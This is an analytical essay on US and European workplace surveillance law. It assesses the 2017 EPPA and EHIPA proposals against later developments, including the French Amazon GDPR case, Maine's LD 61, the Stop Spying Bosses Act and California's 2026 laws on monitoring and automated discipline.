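| Proposed law | Whom it would cover | What it would restrict | Could a worker waive it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omnibus privacy law | Everyone, at work or elsewhere | Collection and use of personal data of all kinds | Yes, by consenting |
| Employee Privacy Protection Act (EPPA) | Workers | Monitoring outside the workplace or off duty | No |
| Employee Health Information Privacy Act (EHIPA) | Workers whose health data come from a program or device connected to the job | Access to the data by employers and vendors, and its sale | Partly, since a worker could permit a sale |

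The model for the omnibus law was the European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995, which national regulators enforced. (The article says that the European Commission was "considering" a stronger General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR. The Union had already adopted it in April 2016.)

Ajunwa and colleagues have three objections to an American law of this kind. First, they argue that a law covering all data in all settings has to rely on notice and consent, and that consent is "essentially ceremonial" when the employer can fire a worker for refusing. Second, they expect employers to define whatever they collect as work-related. An employer can present nearly any monitoring as an effort to improve productivity, much as the *Telegraph* presented its desk sensors as a way to save energy. Third, they cite the privacy scholar Paul Schwartz's point that a definition of privacy that must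 work for all people and all data tends to settle at the lowest common denominator, which they think is too low for data about a worker's health.

EPPA, which shares its initials with the 1988 polygraph law, would limit monitoring to "actual workplaces and actual work tasks", so employers could not track a worker's location or activities anywhere else. It would also ban productivity apps from monitoring workers off duty, even when using the app was a condition of the job. Workers could not waive this protection, just as they cannot waive the minimum wage. If Myrna Arias's account of Xora was accurate, EPPA would have made her employer's off-duty tracking illegal, regardless of anything she had signed.

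EHIPA would extend existing health privacy law, such as HIPAA, to health information from any wellness program or device connected to a person's employment. It would set rules on which fitness tracker data employers and vendors could see. Nobody could sell the data without the worker's permission, and a worker who left the job could ask to have the record destroyed.

The rule on sales is odd in this article, because an employer that can make a worker sign a monitoring policy can also make her sign a permission to sell her data. EHIPA therefore has the same weakness that Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz find in the omnibus law. The right to deletion also applies only after the employer has had years to use the data. And because EHIPA would rely on HIPAA, workers might still be unable to sue.

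The article sketches both proposals in a few paragraphs and does not say which agency would enforce them, what the penalties would be or whether workers could sue. The proposals also overlap less than their order, from broad to narrow, implies. EHIPA would cover heart-rate readings that an employer's device took during a shift and EPPA would not, so Congress would have good reason to pass both.

### Freedom of contract and innovation

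Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz anticipate two criticisms of EPPA. One is that a rule workers cannot waive interferes with freedom of contract by forbidding a deal both sides may want. They reply that undue influence negates the intent a contract requires.

This is a weak reply, because undue influence in American contract law is much narrower than unequal bargaining power. It generally requires one person to dominate another or to abuse a relationship of trust, and courts decide it contract by contract. If needing a job were enough to show undue influence, workers could also escape the wages and hours they had agreed to under the same pressure. The comparison with the minimum wage is a stronger argument, because Congress already sets some terms that workers can't bargain away, whether or not a particular worker who would accept less was under undue influence.

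The other criticism is that EPPA would hold back technology that could benefit work. Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz answer that workers could still get the same technology from third parties for their own use. That is true of a fitness band but less true of tools that are useful only when many colleagues carry them, such as the badges from Sociometric Solutions, a Boston firm. These badges contain a microphone, a location sensor and an accelerometer, and are meant to show how interactions between employees affect performance. But the criticism is still weak, because EPPA would probably let employers use such badges during working hours.

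### Europe as a test

The objection to consent in "Limitless Worker Surveillance" fits European law poorly. In 2001 the Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of Europe's data protection regulators, advised employers to rely on consent only where a worker has a genuine free choice and can withdraw without suffering for it. Regulators have generally kept to that view under the GDPR. Employers in Europe therefore usually need a legal ground for monitoring other than consent, and having workers sign policies does not provide one.

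In December 2023 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the company's large warehouses there, €32 million. Each worker had a scanner that recorded tasks as they happened, and Amazon turned the scans into indicators of quality, productivity and inactivity. According to the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the regulator did not question Amazon's need for the scanners, but it found three of the indicators illegal. One, which Amazon called "Stow Machine Gun", flagged any item that a worker scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Another flagged scanners idle for ten minutes or more, and the third flagged gaps of one to ten minutes. The regulator also objected that Amazon kept every worker's detailed figures for 31 days, when weekly statistics would have been enough for appraisals and training.

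CNIL's decision on the three indicators depended on whether Amazon could rely on its "legitimate interest", not on whether the workers had consented. Legitimate interest is a legal ground that requires the employer's aim to justify the intrusion. CNIL decided that the monitoring was excessive for Amazon's aim.

France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, disagreed in December 2025 and cut the fine to €15 million. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the court found all three indicators lawful. It accepted that the 1.25-second flag existed to catch storage errors and did not dictate how fast anyone worked. The idle-time indicator ignored shorter pauses, and the indicator that tracked them applied only just before and after scheduled breaks. But the court upheld the finding on the 31-day retention period, because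 Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep each indicator that long. Amazon did not contest some other breaches, including poor security for its video surveillance. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, ranks the reduced fine 37th out of 3,050.

The objection about consent therefore applies only if Congress passed an omnibus law that made consent sufficient. "Limitless Worker Surveillance" partly concedes this by saying that such a law would be a "pyrrhic victory" in the United States, where most employment is at-will. (French employers need a genuine reason to dismiss someone.) But its reason is that broad laws inherently give power to notice and consent, and the European example contradicts that.

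The worry that employers will define everything as work-related is better supported. The Council of State accepted Amazon's account of what its indicators were for, so Amazon is allowed to time some of its workers' scans to a fraction of a second. But Amazon also had to prove that it needed to keep the data, and it failed to do so.

In its objection about the lowest common denominator, the article wrongly describes the omnibus approach as operating "without regard to the sensitivity of the data at issue". The 1995 directive, the article's own model for that approach, had stricter rules for health data. So does the GDPR, which also lets member states add specific rules for employment. Delay would have been a more practical objection. The French regulator inspected Amazon's warehouses in November 2019, and the final ruling came six years later.

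A general law also has the advantage of not depending on who counts as an employee. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated decisions about its drivers. CNIL's *Décisions automatisées* traces the French side of the case to a complaint by a human rights group representing more than 170 drivers. The case was not about monitoring, but it shows a difficulty with EPPA. The article says that EPPA would protect "all workers", yet it bases the law on the relationship between employer and employee and compares it with the minimum wage, which does not cover independent contractors. The article's examples include freelancers on Upwork, whose software took six random screenshots every hour.

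### Working hours and working from home

EPPA would have permitted Amazon's scanners because they recorded work tasks in a warehouse during working hours. It would also have permitted much of the monitoring that "Limitless Worker Surveillance" criticizes, including the sensors in UPS trucks, keystroke loggers on office computers and the shriveling tree in BetterWorks. The *Telegraph*'s desk sensors would probably have been legal too, unless a court decided that leaving a desk for the bathroom was not part of an "actual work task".

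This is a large gap for a law meant to address limitless surveillance, but it is deliberate. In their conclusion, Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz grant that employers have "a reasonable interest" in productivity and in discouraging misconduct. They deny only that this interest outweighs privacy in parts of life traditionally separate from work. EPPA would most help people whose employers monitor them there, such as the truckers whose companies could locate them off duty, but it would do almost nothing for a warehouse worker with an exhausting scan rate.

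EPPA is harder to apply to people who work at home. If a home is "outside the workplace", EPPA would forbid an employer to log anything a remote worker does on a company laptop in her kitchen, even for security. If the kitchen becomes a workplace during working hours, the employer may be free to switch on a webcam there. "Limitless Worker Surveillance" cites a 79 percent rise in remote work between 2005 and 2012, and software that can detect children crying in the background of a home-office call, but its outline of EPPA contains no rule for working at home.

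The reference to "actual work tasks" could solve this problem by permitting a record of the documents that the woman in the kitchen edits while forbidding software that listens for her children. But somebody would have to decide which activities count as work, and the authors objected to an omnibus law partly because employers would make that decision.

### Bodie's review and the authors' later work

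Matt Bodie reviewed the article in Jotwell in November 2017. Jotwell, short for "The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)", publishes reviews of work its reviewers like, so his reservations are more informative than his praise. Bodie called the article an important contribution and credited Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz with seeing where technology was taking workplace privacy. He found it ironic that they expected the broadest of the three laws to fail because it would have too many exceptions.

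His main reservation was that Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz "assume that sustained and continuous observation is noxious and enervating". This criticism is largely fair. They do report stress, injuries and a risk of discrimination, but those harms depend on what an employer does with the monitoring. They call the loss of privacy "a harm in and of itself" but offer little argument for that claim.

The omission matters because of the ban on waivers. If stress and discrimination were the only problems, Congress could regulate those and still let a worker sell her weekend location data for a bonus. To justify overriding her choice, Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz need to explain why she should not be free to sell her privacy. They could have argued that once some workers sell, those who refuse start to look as if they have something to hide, which leaves everyone with a worse choice.

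Ajunwa continued to study productivity apps and wearables in a 2018 article, *Algorithms at Work*, and then turned increasingly to automated hiring. *The Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring* (2021) argues that employers should have to audit their hiring systems for bias. This remedy differs in kind from EPPA, because an audit leaves the technology in use and checks its results. In *The Quantified Worker* (2023), Ajunwa drew on hiring, wellness programs and monitoring to argue that reducing workers to measurements threatens their personhood. The 2017 article had already suggested moving workers' data from the domain of the workplace to "one of personhood", but the book comes closer to supplying the account of harm that Bodie found missing.

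Crawford took a different direction in the labor chapter of *Atlas of AI* (2021), which begins in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. The chapter is mostly about who sets the pace of work and how employers from the early factories onward have used machines to control it. Crawford was more interested there in how employers increasingly treat people like robots than in whether robots will replace people. The chapter criticizes what happens during working hours, where EPPA would do least.

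In *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024, revised February 2025), Sum, Shi and Fox analyzed Reddit posts and interviewed workers from a range of sectors about surveillance on the job. They cite the article on monitoring that extends beyond work, workers' part in their own surveillance and the lack of federal law. They also see limits in consent and gaps in the GDPR, so they share Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz's doubts about leaving the matter to a general privacy law.

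### Privacy or bargaining power

Other scholars start from the employer's power. In *Worker Surveillance and Class Power*, Brishen Rogers, a law professor at Georgetown, accepts that monitoring can erode privacy and encourage discrimination, but asks what else employers gain from it. He answers at length in his book *Data and Democracy at Work* (2023), arguing that companies often use data-driven technology as "a power resource" against their workers and that labor law lets them. Equitable Growth's *Workplace surveillance is becoming the new normal for U.S. workers* summarizes part of the mechanism: employers use technology to reduce the skill a job needs, which weakens the people doing it. Workers who are easy to replace have less bargaining power, even if their employer never learns anything private about them.

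The AI Now Institute, which Crawford co-founded, goes further in *Algorithmic Management*, arguing that workplace surveillance "has little to do with productivity, efficiency, or safety" and that its purpose is control. This is too sweeping, since a device that warns a worker of heat stress is plainly about safety. The institute cites Bodie's 2023 post *Beyond Privacy* for its broader point that information is a source of power.

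If power is the problem, an individual right to privacy is at best a partial remedy. *Data Rights for Workers* argues that the law should recognize workers' collective interests in data and give workers a real say in how employers use the technology. Collective bargaining could also cover things that EPPA would not, such as how fast a warehouse may expect its staff to scan.

"Limitless Worker Surveillance" is vulnerable to this criticism because it blames unequal bargaining power for making consent worthless and notes the decline of unions, but none of its three proposals would give workers more bargaining power. In its opening example, pressure from staff and their union led the *Telegraph* to remove its sensors, without any use of privacy law. Surveillance can even help unions organize. Rogers also reports, in Boston Review's *Workplace Data Is a Tool of Class Warfare*, that workers at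 an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island unionized in 2022 partly out of frustration with automated productivity monitoring.

But bargaining also has limits, because few American workers belong to a union and union contracts have often left the choice of technology to management. Data & Society's *Challenging Worker Datafication* (2023) treats privacy laws and workplace bargaining as responses to different parts of the problem, which seems right. A right to bargain over scan rates does little for a worker whose workplace has no union, but a ban on off-duty tracking would protect her as soon as it took effect.

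## What Congress and the states have done since 2017

Congress has not passed EPPA, EHIPA or any other general limit on how employers monitor workers. Most of the new laws have come from a few states, and until 2026 many of them required employers to disclose monitoring but did not restrict it.

### New York's notice law and California's privacy act

In May 2022, New York joined Connecticut and Delaware in requiring employers to notify workers of electronic monitoring. A New York employer that monitors calls, e-mail or internet use must give new workers written notice, get a written or electronic acknowledgment from each, and post the notice where everyone can see it. The attorney general can seek $500 for a first violation, rising to $3,000 for a third. Once workers have acknowledged the notice, the employer can monitor them as before. The acknowledgment may also help an employer who later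 has to show consent under the federal Wiretap Act.

California went further. Its main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018, at first exempted most of the data businesses collected about their own staff, but that exemption expired on 1 January 2023. Workers at covered businesses can now ask to see, correct or delete their data and can stop its sale. The law also bars businesses from keeping personal data longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed, according to *AB 1331* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a later bill.

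The act also requires that collection be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to its purpose. This rule matters most for monitoring, because an employer cannot satisfy it just by having workers sign a form. The rule is also an American counterexample to the article's claim that a general privacy law has to rely on notice and consent.

But the act does not cover public employers or many small companies, and workers can sue under it only over certain data breaches. Most other states' general privacy laws exclude employees. So did the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a federal bill that a House committee approved in 2022 but Congress never passed.

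### Federal guidance and its withdrawal

In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, proposed a test for whether workplace monitoring violates the National Labor Relations Act. She would ask the Board to presume a violation if an employer's surveillance and automated management, taken together, would tend to deter a reasonable employee from protected activity such as organizing. The employer could respond that its business need outweighed the harm. Even if it did, the employer would normally have to disclose the technology, its reasons for using it and what it did with the information.

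The test proposed in the general counsel's memo would have covered working hours, which EPPA leaves mostly unregulated. But such a memo only sets out the arguments the general counsel's office will make, and the Board did not adopt the test.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau followed in October 2024 with a circular on dossiers and scores that employers buy from outside companies, including scores based on monitoring. The bureau said the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers many of these products. Under that reading, an employer needs a worker's permission to obtain a report and must give her a copy before using it against her. The right to see the report was useful, but the permission requirement was weak protection in an at-will job, where an employer could generally fire a worker for refusing. The circular also did not cover monitoring that an employer carried out and analyzed itself.

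William Cowen, the Board's acting general counsel, rescinded Abruzzo's memo in February 2025, and the bureau withdrew its circular that May along with dozens of other guidance documents. The two statutes did not change, so workers can still make the same arguments in individual cases, but without the agencies' stated support.

### Maine

Maine has come closest to a general limit on employer surveillance. Its bill, LD 61, became law on 11 January 2026 without the governor's signature, according to the Maine Legislature. JD Supra's *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance* gives an expected effective date of around 14 July.

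Much of LD 61 concerns notice. As Cardman (2026) explains in *Maine Passes Employer Surveillance Law*, employers must tell workers before monitoring them, repeat the notice in writing every year and tell applicants about surveillance during job interviews. The law also bans audio and video monitoring in a worker's home or personal vehicle unless the job requires it. Manatt's *State Law Updates in California, Maine and New York* notes that workers may also refuse to install tracking apps on their own phones.

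The ban on monitoring at home gives remote workers a rule that EPPA lacked. An employer would need a job-based reason to switch on a webcam in a worker's kitchen. But Fisher Phillips' *Workplace Surveillance Bill Clears Maine Legislature* lists broad exclusions, including security cameras and GPS on vehicles that the employer owns. The law would do little for a trucker whose company tracks the truck after hours, and an employer that gives notice can still log every keystroke on an office computer. Fines run from $100 to $500, and workers cannot sue. No state appears to have enacted a broader limit.

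### How the 2017 proposals reached Congress

Ajunwa presented EPPA and EHIPA by name to a House subcommittee on 5 February 2020, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Education and Labor's *The Future of Work* (2021). James Comer, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had argued in his opening statement that existing discrimination laws already applied to new technology. That is a fair point about discrimination, but it does not rebut the case for EPPA, which concerns off-duty tracking of any kind.

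Ten months later the House Education and Workforce Committee's Democratic majority published a report with a similar title, *The Future of Work*. It recommended that Congress consider prohibiting surveillance that extends "outside of work-related activities or locations", which is close to EPPA. The committee had heard the proposal from Ajunwa, and the report quotes her testimony on a different subject, hiring data. It is plausible that she influenced the recommendation, but the resemblance does not prove it.

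Suzanne Bonamici, the Oregon Democrat who chaired the 2020 hearing, now backs the Stop Spying Bosses Act. Senator Bob Casey first introduced a bill of that name in 2023, and Senator Edward Markey and Representative Chris Deluzio reintroduced it in June 2026 as S. 4831 and H.R. 9402. In a statement from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Senator Cory Booker recalled that his grandfather's employer had no technology for monitoring workers once they left the plant. Booker's point is close to the article's thesis, but the statement doesn't mention the article, so this too is only a similarity.

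### The Stop Spying Bosses Act, clause by clause

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2026) would bar employers and their vendors from collecting data about off-duty workers, whether at home or in the company's break room, even with the workers' consent. This ban is the part of the bill most like EPPA.

The ban is probably drafted too broadly. "Collect" includes receiving information, and "employee data" includes anything that relates to the worker, so a literal reading could stop a manager from accepting an off-duty worker's text asking to swap shifts. Congress could easily fix this by exempting information that workers send on their own initiative.

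The bill would forbid employers to collect or use data to identify a health condition or disability unrelated to the worker's job duties, unless another law requires it. This appears to go much further than EHIPA, which would have let wellness programs continue. An accountant's cholesterol, for example, is unrelated to the job, so an employer could hardly run a program like Honeywell's, even through a vendor.

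The bill differs most from EPPA in its rules for working hours. An employer could collect data only for certain purposes, such as safety, product quality, payroll or a periodic review of performance. The collection would have to be "strictly necessary" for a purpose the employer had disclosed, and the "least invasive" way of achieving it. The employer would also have to monitor as few people as possible, as rarely as possible, and collect no more data than it needed.

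These tests could prohibit many practices that EPPA would have allowed. A company would struggle to justify using a keystroke logger to check whether its staff finished their work, because it could look at the work instead. The bill also defines a periodic review as one covering at least a full calendar day, which would make it hard to score warehouse staff minute by minute. The tests would also apply at home, where an employer could keep a record of edited documents but would have trouble defending software that listens for children.

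The effect of "strictly necessary" would depend heavily on who interpreted it. In the French case against Amazon, the regulator and the country's highest administrative court applied a similar test to the same three indicators and reached opposite conclusions.

The bill would bar employers and their vendors from selling or licensing workers' data to anyone, and from passing it to third parties unless a law required it. The ban on sales corrects a weakness in EHIPA, which would have allowed a sale with the worker's permission. These limits would address much of the sharing that the Northeastern researchers found.

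An employer would need a worker's consent only to transfer data to a vendor, and the worker would have to opt in each time. A company that uses an outside payroll service could have to ask every worker every payday. The choice would also mean little to an at-will worker unless the law stopped her employer from punishing her for refusing.

EHIPA would have let a departing worker ask for her health record to be destroyed. The bill would cover all her data and require deletion without a request. The employer could keep only what it still reasonably needed, and for no more than three years after she left. A worker who never thought to ask would therefore do better under the bill, though one who asked quickly might have had her health record destroyed sooner under EHIPA.

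The bill also specifies much that Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz left open. It covers applicants and independent contractors as well as employees, but exempts employers with fewer than 11 people. Workers could see and correct their data, and a new division of the Department of Labor would oversee the law. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which endorsed the bill, workers could also hold employers accountable in court.

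The U.S. Senate referred the *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2026) to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on 18 June, the day the bill was introduced. The official record lists no later action. The bill's eight sponsors are seven Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

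### California's laws of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on AI and work, including three on surveillance and automated management. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that California had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership". All three surveillance and management bills had lost a good deal on the way to his desk:

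| Bill | Earlier version | Law as signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AB 1331 | No monitoring in bathrooms, locker rooms, changing areas, lactation spaces, break rooms or cafeterias, with exceptions; workers could leave trackers behind off duty (June 2025) | No monitoring in bathrooms, with exceptions; employees can leave trackers behind when entering one |
| AB 1883 | No inferences about emotions, gait or protected activity; no neural data; facial recognition only for unlocking devices and secure areas (April 2026) | No AI surveillance tools that infer emotions or collect neural data |
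| SB 947 | A person must independently investigate discipline based mainly on software; workers can get a copy of 12 months of data (June 2026) | A person must corroborate the decision; employees can get a description of their data |

AB 1331 and AB 1883 set no starting date, so they should take effect on 1 January 2027. SB 947 starts on 1 July 2027.

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored AB 1331, wanted workers to be able to "rest, talk, eat, and organize without the boss watching". Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that hundreds of people may use a cafeteria at once and that nobody there expects the privacy of a bathroom. They said cameras in break rooms helped them deal with theft, harassment, drug sales and weapons. Local governments worried about how the bill would affect emergency alarms for teachers and body cameras for police.

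The opponents had a reasonable case on cameras in cafeterias, but it does not explain why the final law also leaves out locker rooms and lactation spaces, where the risk of theft hardly justifies tracking people. An older California law still bans audio and video recording in locker rooms and changing rooms, but it does not cover location badges.

Even the bathroom rule has exceptions that weaken it. GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), a legislative tracking page with the final text, shows that an employer may require a badge in the bathroom for identification or safety, as long as the badge has no AI and does not detect or record sound or video. Employers may also check a device for a worker's "one-time entry and exit". The 2025 version allowed such checks only for health and safety, and prohibited using them to track how often a worker used the bathroom. Without those conditions, the law may not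 stop an employer from timing bathroom breaks, a practice Amazon workers have complained about.

**AB 1883**, a California law, forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognize or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) describes a headband that reads brainwaves to detect tiredness, and quotes unions on software that judged the tone of call-center workers for MetLife and Humana. The unions argued that such tools may misread people from other cultures. Business groups wanted to keep tools that detect shouting, calls for help or unsafe driving. They also objected to a clause on protected activity, saying that a camera cannot turn itself off during a strike. The final law drops that clause.

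The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces, permits surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if" they do not do the two forbidden things. If the condition applies only to "otherwise", an employer could use the brainwave headband by calling it a safety measure. The April version clearly ruled that out.

The committee's analysis is also the clearest evidence that lawmakers have used "Limitless Worker Surveillance". It cites the article for the history of monitoring, including Pinkerton's agents and Ford's stopwatch. The analysis opens by saying that "the right to privacy should not be a commodity" exchanged for a job, which closely resembles the article's premise, but it cites no source for that line. The article therefore supplied background for AB 1883, but the analysis does not credit it with any of the bill's rules. Neither EPPA nor EHIPA contained a ban on reading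 emotions.

Governor Newsom vetoed a broader version of SB 947 in October 2025, objecting that it required businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" to give notice and restricted the use of customer ratings. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, dropped both provisions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from McNerney's office, calls SB 947 the first law of its kind in the country.

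SB 947 forbids employers only from relying *solely* on an automated system to fire or discipline workers, although news reports described it as a ban on relying on AI to fire people. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the result and must tell the worker in writing that software was the main basis for the decision. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer finds inaccurate or cannot corroborate.

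The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) lets the reviewer rely on the same data the software used. A manager could confirm a warning about idle time by looking at the idle-time log, without asking whether the worker had been helping a colleague. A more useful provision shifts the burden of proof to the employer once someone shows that it used an automated system in a disciplinary decision. The employer must then prove that it followed the rules or did not primarily rely on the system.

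Supporters cited a survey by ResumeBuilder, a résumé company, in which 60 percent of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and layoffs, and a fifth of those let it decide alone. Business groups answered that the bill would burden even small employers using low-risk tools and expose them to costly lawsuits. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the Legislature partly met that objection before the final vote by removing workers' own right to sue and then narrowing the bill from "workers", who included independent contractors, to employees.

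The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce all three laws, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. That amount is small for a company like Amazon unless officials count many violations, but courts can also order an employer to stop breaking the law.

### A company phone on a day off

Suppose a company gives a saleswoman a phone with a location app and has her sign a policy that allows tracking at all times. On her Sunday off she goes to a clinic with the phone, and on Monday her manager can see where she went.

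This is probably legal under current federal law. The company owns the phone and has her signature, and no federal statute generally forbids employers from recording where workers go. The company would break the law if it tracked her to find out whether she was attending a union meeting, or fired her because the clinic visit suggested a disability.

EPPA would make the tracking illegal whatever she had signed, though it is unclear what she could do about it.

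The Stop Spying Bosses Act would also make it illegal to track her location on Sunday if at least 11 people worked for the company. The ban should apply even if the company argues that the phone stored Sunday's locations and sent them on Monday, when she was back on duty, because a sales company does not strictly need to know where she was on Sunday.

The answer is less certain in California. The state's criminal law on location tracking allows it with consent, and federal judges have doubted that the law covers software on a phone. Her better argument is that tracking her on a day off is not "reasonably necessary and proportionate" under the CCPA. This works only if the company is large enough to be covered, which generally means annual revenue above about $26 million, and if state officials take up her case. She could also invoke the privacy right in California's constitution, but the company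 would point to the policy she signed.

None of the three new laws would change this when they take effect. The 2025 version of AB 1331 would have given her the right to leave the phone at home.
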